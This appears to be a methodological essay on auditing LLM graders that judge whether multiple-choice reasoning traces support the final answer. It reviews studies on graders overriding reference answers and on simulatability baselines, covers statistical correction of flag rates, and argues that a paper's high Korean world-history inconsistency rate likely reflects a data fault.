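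GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and considerably stronger models are available now, so an evaluator who uses one of them may see very little of this problem. But evaluators often choose cheap graders because they have thousands of traces to label. Ovalle and colleagues used Llama 4 Scout, which wasn't among the 13 models. The results for its closest relative in the table, Llama 3.3 70B, are not encouraging.

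GPT-5 also missed about half of the broken maths solutions in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, so its good score doesn't mean it reads carefully in general.

### What better prompts achieved

Lee and colleagues then tried to improve GPT-4o's behaviour with different prompts. The table gives the accuracy gaps on SciQ.

| Prompt | Random swaps | Plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
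| Direct instruction to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, majority of several attempts | 65.4 | 11.8 |
| A grading prompt from earlier research | 74.3 | 44.0 |

The direct instruction tells the grader that the reference "may differ from your own knowledge" and forbids overriding it with outside knowledge or personal beliefs. This instruction cut the gap on random swaps by less than a third and barely changed the gap on plausible ones. Trace graders are given similar instructions, for example in *To Reason but Not to Stop*. Such an instruction is easy to include, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that the grader will follow it.

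The worked examples didn't help on SciQ and may have hurt slightly. This matters for *Beg to Differ*, whose prompt relies on examples such as the false Mars trace to show that the grader's own opinion is irrelevant.

Step-by-step reasoning widened the gap on random swaps from 48.7 to 66.2 points. To find out why, the researchers read 50 cases where GPT-4o was right under the standard prompt and wrong with reasoning. In all 50, GPT-4o explicitly overrode the reference in its reasoning. In one case, the question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference and candidate answers are both Bing Russell. GPT-4o notes that the reference is incorrect, recalls that the enemy is Shere Khan, and marks the candidate incorrect. Writing out its reasoning apparently gave the grader a chance to recall the facts and act on them. However, the researchers only read cases where reasoning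 had made the grade worse, so these 50 don't show what reasoning usually does.

Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap on plausible swaps and both gaps on PopQA. The thinking versions of Qwen also did better than the ordinary ones. So reasoning isn't harmful in general, but asking an ordinary model for a few bullet points of reasoning doesn't work as well as using a model trained to reason. Asking a trace grader for an explanation could help or hurt, and only testing that grader with that prompt would show which.

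### From answer keys to traces

All of these experiments test whether a grader follows the reference answer it is given. None of the graders read a reasoning trace, so applying the results to trace grading is an inference. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the same failures arise outside question answering.

The inference is reasonable for correcting, because in both tasks the text conflicts with the grader's memory and the grader is supposed to follow the text. A trace may be harder to overrule than an answer key, since it gives reasons for its conclusion and often repeats it. But the standard instructions tell the grader to treat the key as the target, and a trace has no such status, so a grader may correct a trace it judges to be mistaken.

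Nothing in these experiments corresponds to completing, because every reference was explicit. A vague trace has no explicit answer for the grader to follow, so completing could easily be the more common error. None of the studies covered here measured how often either error happens with truncated traces.

### Simulatability

To measure how much a grader relies on its own knowledge, an evaluator could start by comparing the grader's answers with and without the trace. Researchers who study explanations use the same comparison to measure simulatability, which is how well a reader can predict a model's answers from its explanations.

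The idea is older than today's language models. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to test it with explanations in ordinary language and new questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly, and the explanation is misleading if the model says they can't. Chen, Zhong and colleagues used new questions partly because an explanation often gives away the answer to the original one. Trace graders can't avoid this problem the same way, since they have to infer the answer to the question the trace discusses.

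Chen's readers also needed outside knowledge. To predict a model's answer about pigs from the explanation that omnivores can use chopsticks, for example, a reader has to know that pigs are omnivores. Chen and colleagues told people to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant and to use their own knowledge only for information it left out. If no answer followed, the reader marked the question "unsimulatable", which plays the same role as Unknown.

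A trace grader also needs some of this freedom. If a trace ends with "so it must be the planet with the Great Red Spot", the grader needs outside knowledge to identify the planet as Jupiter. A ban on all outside facts, taken literally, would make it answer Unknown. A better rule would let the grader use its knowledge to work out what the trace refers to, but not to decide which option is true. Chen's rule is too permissive for this purpose, because a truncated trace may leave out the conclusion itself.

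In Chen's study, readers' inferences matched the model's answers about 80% of the time on tasks with two possible answers. This is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have matched if readers hadn't seen the explanations. The explanations helped a lot if that baseline was 50%, but hardly at all if it was 78%.

### What the newer studies found with a baseline

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had language models make each prediction twice. The predictor sees a question, the tested model's answer, and a closely related question. It predicts the answer to the related question first without the model's explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

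normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% is a normalized gain of 33%, because the explanation removed a third of the errors. The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Averaged over five predictors, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, depending on the model, which is a normalized gain of 11.0% to 36.5%.

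But some of that gain might come from any sensible explanation, regardless of which model wrote it. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Across the five families, the borrowed explanations provided about 88% to 95% of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore wasn't specific to the model being predicted, though the remainder is statistically solid.

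*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge. Explanations raised a weaker LLM predictor's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15, because the stronger one already predicted better without them. A strong grader that needs the trace less may also rely more on its own knowledge.

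They also told 28 people to predict the model's answer instead of giving their own. Accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The LLM's predictions matched the people's only about 60% of the time, and random guessing would match 50%. So a baseline measured on the grader is a poor guide to people's performance. People bring their own knowledge to the validation sample, such as that Jupiter is the largest planet, even when the answer key is hidden from them.

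*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) has the most relevant result for trace graders because it compares reasoning traces with explanations that models wrote after answering. Hong and Roth had three small models answer questions about a passage and used GPT-5 mini to predict each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Traces raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 points, compared with only 3 to 4.5 points for the explanations written afterwards.

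GPT-5 mini was then given one model's trace and asked to predict another model. Llama's traces added 24.0 points when the target was Llama and 18.2 points on average when it was one of the other two models. Those two models' own traces added 20.3 points on average, which is a fairer comparison for the 18.2, so Llama's traces helped about 90% as much. They seem to have helped mainly by giving the predictor information about the passage.

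Baselines can also show that a more sophisticated method adds less than it seems to. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Some versions could use tools that read the other model's internal activations. The tools gave useful hints in some cases, but none of the three beat a predictor that only read the transcript. Without that comparison, the tools would have received credit for information already in the transcript.

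### The question-only baseline

To get a baseline for trace grading, the evaluator shows the grader the question and options without the trace and asks which option the model probably chose. The evaluator should do this in a separate conversation so that the grader can't draw on the trace. The grader should also have to pick an option, so that every question has a baseline answer.

In the invented example, the grader named an option for 1,000 inconclusive traces and matched the model on 550 of them. If those answers came entirely from memory, the grader would give the same answers without the traces and match on the same 550, so the normalized gain from the traces would be zero.

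In simulatability research, a more accurate prediction is always better, but that isn't true when grading traces. If the model answered 75% to the World Bank question, a grader that said 75% would have predicted the answer correctly but misread the trace. Evaluators should therefore use the baseline to diagnose the grader rather than to choose the grader with the largest gain.

Comparing the grader's letter with the baseline letter is most useful on traces that people have marked inconclusive. With four options, a grader that picked at random on these traces would match the baseline 25% of the time. A match rate of 90% would be strong evidence of completing, although a vague trace can also lean slightly towards the option the grader already favoured.

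The test needs only one extra call per question, however many models and traces the evaluator has for that question. It can't separate memory from reading when both give the same answer. If the baseline letter matches the trace's conclusion on 80% of the clear traces, only the other 20% can show a correction. A high baseline also doesn't prove bad grading, because a grader that knows the subject well will predict a good model's answers well and may still read every trace faithfully.

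### Traces that argue for a false option

The evaluator can create more cases in which the grader's memory and the trace disagree by editing traces. The evaluator takes a trace that clearly supports the right option, rewrites it to support a wrong one equally clearly, and removes the final answer as usual. The grader should then choose the option that the edited trace supports. The difference between its accuracy on the original and edited traces corresponds to the accuracy gap in the study by Lee and colleagues.

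The results should separate cases where the grader returns the true option from cases where it returns Unknown, because GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 failed so differently. The false option should usually be one of the exam's own wrong options, since an absurd one would probably exaggerate the problem.

A language model can edit the traces to point to a false option, but it may leave a sentence that still favours the right one, in which case Unknown is a fair response. People should therefore read each edited trace to confirm that it points to the false option. Even if 100 edited traces pass this check and the grader follows all of them, its true rate of correcting such traces could be around 3%.

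Real traces that led to wrong answers take less work to obtain than edited ones. If people agree that a real trace clearly argues for the wrong option, it works just as well as an edited one and is more natural. But there may not be many such traces, and they will tend to come from hard questions, where the grader is less confident in its own answer and so less likely to substitute it for the trace's.

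Neither kind measures how often a grader completes an inconclusive trace, because the traces are clear. To measure this, the evaluator can delete the decisive steps from a clear trace until people call it inconclusive, then count how often the grader still names the original option. This seems worth checking because Mittal and Arike's graders hardly noticed when large parts of a mathematical solution were missing.

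### Invented facts

A grader can't answer a question from memory if the facts in it are invented. Suppose the question asks which of four invented moons, Orvel, Tace, Bress and Minnow, is the largest. The trace gives the sizes of Orvel, Tace and Bress, rules each of them out, and stops. The grader should infer Minnow, and it can only do so from the trace.

This shows how well the grader can follow an argument when it has to rely on the text. Combined with the other tests, it helps to distinguish a grader that knows too much from one that reads badly:

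| Grader | Inconclusive trace, familiar subject | Clear trace for a false option | Clear trace about invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the trace | Unknown | The false option | The trace's option |
| Completes vague traces | Its baseline answer | The false option | The trace's option |
| Corrects false traces | Unknown | The true option or Unknown | The trace's option |
| Reads badly | Often wrong | Often wrong | Often wrong |

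A real grader will show a mixture of these patterns, so the evaluator has to look at rates over many traces.

The drawback is that someone has to write both the questions and the traces. The tested model can't produce the traces from memory, because it hasn't been trained on the facts either, though it could reason from a short invented passage. Replacing the names in real traces is less work. The World Bank trace could describe four imaginary countries and an imaginary bank, so that the grader couldn't recall the 75% figure.

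Tests with invented facts can't measure how often the grader answers from memory on real questions, because it has no memory of those facts to use. A good result on them only rules out poor reading as an explanation for failures elsewhere. Invented facts may also make the task easier by removing distracting associations, or harder by making the grader keep track of unfamiliar names.

### Hiding the question

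Hiding the question from a grader makes it harder for the grader to answer from its own knowledge. This was particularly important in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, which looked for traces that conclude the correct answer when the model then gives a wrong one. A grader that answered from memory would wrongly report many such cases.

GPT-4o regraded a sample. Of the cases in which the original grader had found a correct trace behind a wrong answer, GPT-4o agreed on 86%, found no clear conclusion in 13%, and named a different letter in 1%. This is decent evidence that the labels don't just reflect one grader's errors, unless both graders made the same mistake. The 13% might include readable traces that were hard to interpret without the question, but the published figures don't show how many.

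In the printed example, the trace contains "the correct answer is C", so a grader needs only the letter. With a truncated trace, hiding the question can make sound reasoning impossible to interpret. A grader that can't see the options can't tell which one "It has to be the largest one" refers to. It would answer Unknown, and the evaluator would count a failure that the experiment itself had caused.

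A compromise is to hide the question but show the options. If the options are four planets, this lets the grader match the reasoning to a letter without telling it whether the question asked for the largest planet or the hottest. It doesn't work if the options are full sentences that reveal the question, like the two earlier ones about population growth in Africa. Many traces also begin by restating the question, so the evaluator would have to remove the restatement.

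Hiding the question requires no extra calls if the prompt without it replaces the normal one. To use it as a test, a sample has to be graded twice, with and without the question, and people have to read the traces whose labels change, because the labels alone don't show why they changed. If a letter turns into Unknown, the grader may have used its memory in the normal version, or it may have needed the question to understand the trace.

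### Asking for quotations

Evaluators can also make the grader show where in the trace it found the answer. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a grader to extract features from traces about matching and allocation problems. The grader must quote the trace word for word where it can, avoid inventing content, and return an empty field if nothing is relevant. A program can then check that each quotation occurs in the trace.

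This takes almost no extra work, and it would expose a grader's false claim that the World Bank trace mentions 75%. But a real quotation can still fail to support the label. For example, a grader could quote the sentence about India and China having large populations as evidence for 75%. Traces that work by elimination are also hard to support with a quotation, because the evidence is spread over several sentences and none of them names the answer. Quotations are therefore most useful for deciding which traces a person should read. That person could start with traces where the grader's letter matches its question-only answer and the quoted text never mentions that option.

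## From individual grades to a reported inconsistency rate

An evaluator with thousands of graded traces will usually boil them down to one number. Ovalle and colleagues use the trace inconsistency rate:

trace inconsistency rate = (contradictions + Unknowns) / graded traces

A trace is a contradiction if the grader infers a different option from the one the model chose. The inconsistency rate counts contradictions and Unknowns equally, so it depends on how readily the grader picks Unknown. Suppose 10 of 1,000 traces are contradictions. The rate is 2% if the grader marks another 10 as Unknown, and 5% if it marks another 40.

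It's better to report the two separately. A model that argues for B and answers C has a problem, but a model that finds no decisive reason and then guesses may be doing the best it can on an exam. If the grader has a separate label for traces it can't read, the evaluator should leave those out of both numbers and report how many there were.

Ovalle and colleagues publish only the combined rate. They describe a 13.3% rate as 1 in 8 responses having reasoning that contradicts the final answer, but some of those responses were presumably graded Unknown.

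The denominator also needs checking, because the researchers kept only responses with a valid letter from A to D, and it is unclear whether that letter was the tested model's or the grader's. If it was the grader's, they would have excluded every Unknown from the results.

The percentages suggest they meant the tested model's. Llama 3.3 70B got 65.0% of the English global facts questions right, and the grader flagged 10.77% of those right answers. With 100 questions in the subject, these figures fit only if 65 answers were right and 7 of those were flagged. So no English response is missing, even though this subject produces many vague traces.

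In Arabic, the same model's figures are 59.26% and 9.38%, which are only possible if 32 of 54 answers were right and 3 of those 32 were flagged. The other 46 responses are missing. Some may only have been badly formatted, but a model that reaches no conclusion is also more likely to end without a valid letter. The filter therefore probably removes some of the inconclusive traces that the Unknown option is meant to catch, and more of them in some languages than in others.

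### False flags when inconsistency is rare

Suppose 200 of 10,000 traces (2%) are inconsistent. The grader correctly flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 3% of the 9,800 consistent traces. That makes 160 correct flags and 294 false ones, so the reported inconsistency rate is 4.5% and about two thirds of the flags are false.

This also distorts comparisons, as two variations on the example show.

| Invented case | True rate | Good traces flagged | Reported rate | Share of flags that are false |
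|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 3% | 4.5% | 65% |
| Twice as many bad traces | 4% | 3% | 6.1% | 47% |
| Grader misreads good traces more often | 2% | 6% | 7.5% | 79% |

Doubling the true inconsistency rate raises the reported rate by only a third, while doubling the grader's false flags raises it by two thirds. If translated traces are harder for the grader to read than English ones, a language can have a much higher reported rate than English even when the models reason equally well in both.

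The number of false flags in a dataset can't exceed the total number of flags. In *Beg to Differ*, the grader flagged only 0.91% of one model's English traces, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.9% of that model's good English traces. For the languages with high rates, this limit is too loose to be reassuring.

### Correcting the rate

If an evaluator knows the grader's error rates, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Let *π* be the true rate, *r* the reported rate, *s* the share of bad traces that the grader flags and *f* the share of good traces that it flags. The reported rate combines the correct and false flags:

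*r* = *sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)

Solving for *π* gives

*π* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, this is (0.0454 − 0.03) / (0.8 − 0.03) = 0.02, the 2% we started from. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) derived this formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen correction, for medical tests, where the share of people who test positive is also a bad estimate of the share who are ill. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the correction for LLM graders.

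The evaluator has to estimate *s* and *f* from traces that people have labelled, and when bad traces are rare, a small error in *f* is enough to ruin the result. With 100 good traces and a true *f* of 3%, anywhere from 1 to 5 false flags would be unsurprising.

| False flags among 100 good traces | Estimated *f* | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 3% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 5% | Below zero |

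Errors in *s* matter much less. If the evaluator believed the grader caught only 60% of bad traces, the corrected rate would be 2.7%.

The variance formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues shows why. In the notation used here, with *n* graded traces, *m*₁ labelled bad traces and *m*₀ labelled good ones, it is approximately

[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *π*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *π*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *f*)²

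When *π* is 0.02, the coefficient of the *f* term is 0.96 and that of the *s* term is 0.0004. With 100 good and 20 bad traces in the validation sample, uncertainty about *f* accounts for 97% of the variance, and the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which is too large to be useful for estimating a rate of 2%.

If people can label 1,200 traces from the batch being graded, there are better ways to use their time than doing the correction. The table gives approximate margins of error for the example, assuming people's labels are correct.

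| What the evaluator does with 1,200 human labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Label random traces, estimate *s* and *f*, and correct the grader's rate | 1.4 points |
| Label random traces and ignore the grader | 0.8 points |
| Label 200 flagged and 1,000 unflagged traces, and estimate the share of bad ones in each group | 0.5 points |

In this example, the correction does worse than using the human labels alone. By Lee, Zeng and colleagues' criterion, it would do better only if the grader wrongly flagged fewer than about 1% of good traces. They also found that none of the seven graders they assessed this way did well enough for the correction to beat human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better.

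Sampling flagged and unflagged traces separately works best because it uses the grader to find where bad traces are common. The correction's one advantage is that the validation traces can come from another batch with a different share of bad traces, provided the grader makes errors at the same rates in both batches.

That assumption often fails. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had LLM graders judge whether two models had answered exam questions correctly. On biology questions, Mistral Large's *s* − *f*, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 when grading Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 when grading Gemma 3 12B. Correcting one model's score with the grader's error rates on the other could reverse the two models' ranking, with high apparent confidence. Error rates measured on English traces are therefore a poor basis for correcting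 results on Korean traces.

The same algebra works for separate contradiction and Unknown rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues replace *s* and *f* with a table of how often the grader gives each label to traces of each true kind. With three kinds of trace (consistent, contradictory and inconclusive), the table has nine rates. Estimating them requires enough labelled examples of each kind, which again means finding rare traces.

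### What *Beg to Differ* reports

Ovalle and colleagues ran their grader, Llama 4 Scout, over 66,615 responses from six models in six languages. They describe seven fact-based subjects in the text but report detailed results for eleven, including business ethics and logical fallacies. Seven subjects of this size would give only about 51,000 responses, so the overall figures must cover more than seven, probably all eleven.

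This table gives the trace inconsistency rate in percent.

| Model | English | Spanish | Hindi | Arabic | Ukrainian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.61 | 3.99 | 6.87 | 6.12 | 3.71 | 12.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.81 | 4.24 | 6.92 | 5.94 | 4.91 | 11.72 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.16 | 2.28 | 4.44 | 4.04 | 2.28 | 9.81 |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking | 0.91 | 1.71 | 3.23 | 3.15 | 2.38 | 8.50 |
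| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.11 | 3.50 | 7.96 | 4.51 | 3.75 | 9.63 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.96 | 2.64 | 7.80 | 5.77 | 4.46 | 13.30 |

The rates run from 0.9% to 3.1% in English and from 8.5% to 13.3% in Korean. The researchers conclude that traces in non-Latin scripts are at least twice as likely to be misaligned with their answers as traces in Latin scripts. They also conclude that models often get the right answer for the wrong reasons in languages with less training text.

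These rates are hard to reconcile with the validation sample, where the grader disagreed with people on 9 of 24 traces. Averaged over the table, the grader disagreed with the tested model on about 5% of traces, or one or two in 24. If the sample was typical, people must have disagreed with the tested model on at least seven of the 24 traces, nearly 30%. So if human judgment is the standard, the reported rates could be several times too low.

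The sample is tiny and may not be typical. But a large gap between people and the grader is believable, because people were told to require sufficient evidence, while the grader could copy any answer left in the text. False flags and missed traces can both be common, and the published data don't show which matters more.

Llama 4 Scout also graded its own traces. Its rates aren't unusually low, so there is no obvious sign that it graded itself leniently. But agreement between a model's answer and its own later reading would be weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested how consistently ten models applied a concept when writing something and when evaluating it later. The more consistent models were also more prone to mistakes that physicians had confirmed in medical cases.

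Consistency also varied widely between models. When models had to write a right answer with wrong reasoning and then judge it, agreement beyond chance was perfect for GPT-4o and absent for GPT-5. We therefore can't assume that a model will either recognize or miss the flaws in its own traces.

### Right answers and wrong answers

In English, the grader flagged 1.81% of Llama 3.3 70B's right answers and 10.57% of its wrong ones. It flagged wrong answers more often than right ones for every model in every language. The next table shows the average of the six models' published rates, in percent.

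| Language | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.4 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| Spanish | 3.1 | 1.4 | 12.3 |
| Hindi | 6.2 | 1.9 | 21.4 |
| Arabic | 4.9 | 1.5 | 18.2 |
| Ukrainian | 3.6 | 1.3 | 13.9 |
| Korean | 10.9 | 7.9 | 22.5 |

Poorer reasoning is the obvious explanation. A model that doesn't know the answer will often write a vague trace and then guess, usually wrongly. Ovalle and colleagues lean towards this view and suggest that inconsistency could be a warning sign that a model is unsure.

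A grader that uses outside knowledge would produce the same pattern, because it disagrees with the model mostly when the model is wrong. To account for the whole gap for Llama 3.3 70B in English, the grader would have to replace the trace's conclusion with another answer on about 9% of the wrong answers. That rate is plausible, given how often graders overruled false answer keys.

The stored grades could help distinguish these explanations. If the grader is correcting wrong answers from memory, its letters on the flagged traces should often match the answer key. If the traces are vague, most of the flags should be Unknowns. A match can also occur because the trace argues for the right option before the model picks a wrong one, so someone would still have to read the matching traces.

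Part of the difference between languages comes from accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B gets more questions wrong in Hindi than in English, and wrong answers are flagged more often. If it were as accurate in Hindi as in English, with the same Hindi flag rates for right and wrong answers, its overall Hindi rate would be about 5.1% instead of 6.9%, which would remove nearly half of the gap with English.

The most surprising rates are those for right answers, which are between 1.3% and 1.9% in every language except Korean, with Ukrainian slightly below English. The claim that models often reach right answers for the wrong reasons in lower-resourced languages depends almost entirely on the Korean result.

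### The Korean world history results

The Korean figure depends almost entirely on one subject, world history. The next table leaves out Llama 4 Scout because it was grading itself. For the other five models, the grader flagged between 44% and 51% of the right answers to Korean world history questions. In the other five languages, it flagged at most 1.9% of any model's right answers to world history questions.

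It's hard to believe that five models from two families all lose the ability to justify their answers in one subject and one language, when they still answered 77% to 86% of these questions correctly. Long historical passages don't explain the result, because European history questions also use them, and the Korean inconsistency rate among correct answers there was 0.83% for Llama 3.3 70B and 2.0% for Qwen2.5 32B.

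A fault in the data is much more likely. Since accuracy was high, the models must have received sensible questions, and the answer key must have matched them. So the problem probably arose later, when the researchers translated the traces or paired them with questions for the grader. For example, the grader may have received the trace for one question with the text of another. It would then choose Unknown or a roughly random letter, unless the trace still stated its answer and the grader copied it. Because of such copying, more than half of the pairs could be wrong even though the grader flagged only about half of the traces.

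*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) took its Korean questions from a professional translation released by OpenAI, while its Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Ukrainian questions came from Google Translate, with people editing some of the output. The two sources could easily list their questions in different orders, though this doesn't explain why only world history would be affected.

Mismatched rows have turned up in this exam before. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes a check on an Arabic version of MMLU, the English exam behind Global MMLU. The researchers translated the questions back into English and measured how similar each was to its supposed original. Pairs below a certain similarity were consistently mismatched, so the researchers excluded them. Running the same check on Korean world history would take little effort.

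World history makes up about 12% of the questions. To show how much this subject affects each model's overall Korean rate, the table estimates what that rate would be if the grader had flagged 1% of the model's right answers in world history, as it did in other languages. The estimate does not adjust the flags on wrong answers, although the fault probably inflated those too.

| Model | Korean world history, right answers | Korean overall, reported | Korean overall, estimated | Hindi overall, reported |
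|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.1% | 11.7% | 6.6% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 50.0% | 9.8% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking | 44.1% | 8.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 44.7% | 9.6% | 5.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 47.6% | 13.3% | 9.0% | 7.8% |

The estimates are rough because the share of missing responses varies by subject. But Korean now looks similar to Hindi rather than far worse than every other language.

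The differences in the paper's main comparisons also shrink. Averaged over these five models, the rate for non-Latin scripts falls from 6.0% to about 4.9%, compared with 2.6% for Latin scripts. That is still a clear difference, but slightly less than the factor of two the researchers report. The gap between higher- and lower-resourced languages falls from 2.7 percentage points to about 0.4, which is too small to support any conclusion about resources.

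### When the letters don't match

A mismatch can also affect a single question. In the population growth example, the grader followed the trace's argument for D, the steady-growth option, but returned A.

A misreading is the most likely cause, since the two options share most of their words. But a change in the order of the options would also fit the grader's output well. If the grader had received the options with A and D swapped, the trace would endorse the letter D while describing the text listed under A, which could be why the grader marked both as favoured. The paper prints the options in the same order as the trace, so to test this the researchers would have to check the exact prompt the grader received. The grader may also have used outside knowledge if the answer key gives A.

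An evaluator can test for misreading by grading the trace several times with the options in different orders, changing the letters in the trace to match. A grader that follows the argument will choose the steady-growth option every time.

Translation can also make it impossible to match a trace to a single letter. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from a Slovenian version of MMLU, where the options "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" became identical. A trace supporting that wording would fit both letters equally well, so a grader could reasonably choose either letter or Unknown.

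### An audit routine

An evaluator should start by breaking the rates down by subject, language and model, since this requires no new grading. Among traces that reach right answers, an overall Korean rate of 10% can come mainly from one subject near 50%, with most others near 1% or 2%, rather than from a problem with Korean in general.

The cause of a high rate can often be inferred from which subjects, languages and models it appears in. For Llama 3.3 70B, the inconsistency rates for correct answers in global facts are between 9% and 13% in English, Spanish, Hindi and Arabic. This suggests that the rates come from the questions, which often ask for statistics that a model can recall but not derive. A high rate for every model in one subject and one language suggests a problem with the data. Rates from small groups are uncertain, since 7 flags among 65 answers could easily have been 3 or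 12.

The next step is to read flags, starting with the groups that stand out. The reader needs everything the grader received, along with the original question, the untranslated trace and the model's final answer. Each flag then goes into one of these categories:

- the trace supports a different option
- the trace is inconclusive
- the grader misread a clear trace
- the input is broken, for example by a bad translation or the wrong question

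If the normal rate is 1%, about 49 of every 50 flags on traces with right answers in Korean world history would belong in the last category. Reading two or three of them would almost certainly have exposed the problem. Elsewhere the causes will be more mixed, and reading 50 flagged traces per language would be a reasonable start. The evaluator should also read some unflagged traces.

Broken inputs need to be repaired before regrading. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes an audit of MILU, an exam benchmark in Indian languages, that found 480 cases of missing figures or passages. If the missing material can't be recovered, the question should be dropped for every model and language to keep the comparison fair.

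Finally, the evaluator can rerun the grading with a second model, preferably from a different family than the first grader and the models under test. Ovalle and colleagues suggest a majority vote of three graders. With two graders, the evaluator could count a trace as bad only when both flag it. If their errors were independent, the share of good traces wrongly flagged in the invented example would fall from 3% to 0.09%, and only about 6% of the remaining flags would be false. But both graders would flag only 64% of the bad traces, so the reported rate would be 1.4%, which is too low.

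Real graders share some errors because they read the same ambiguous sentences and translations. If the second grader repeated half of the first one's false flags, more than half of the flags they agreed on would still be false. If the Korean world history traces are paired with the wrong questions, a second grader would flag them too, so it makes sense to read some flags before paying for another run.
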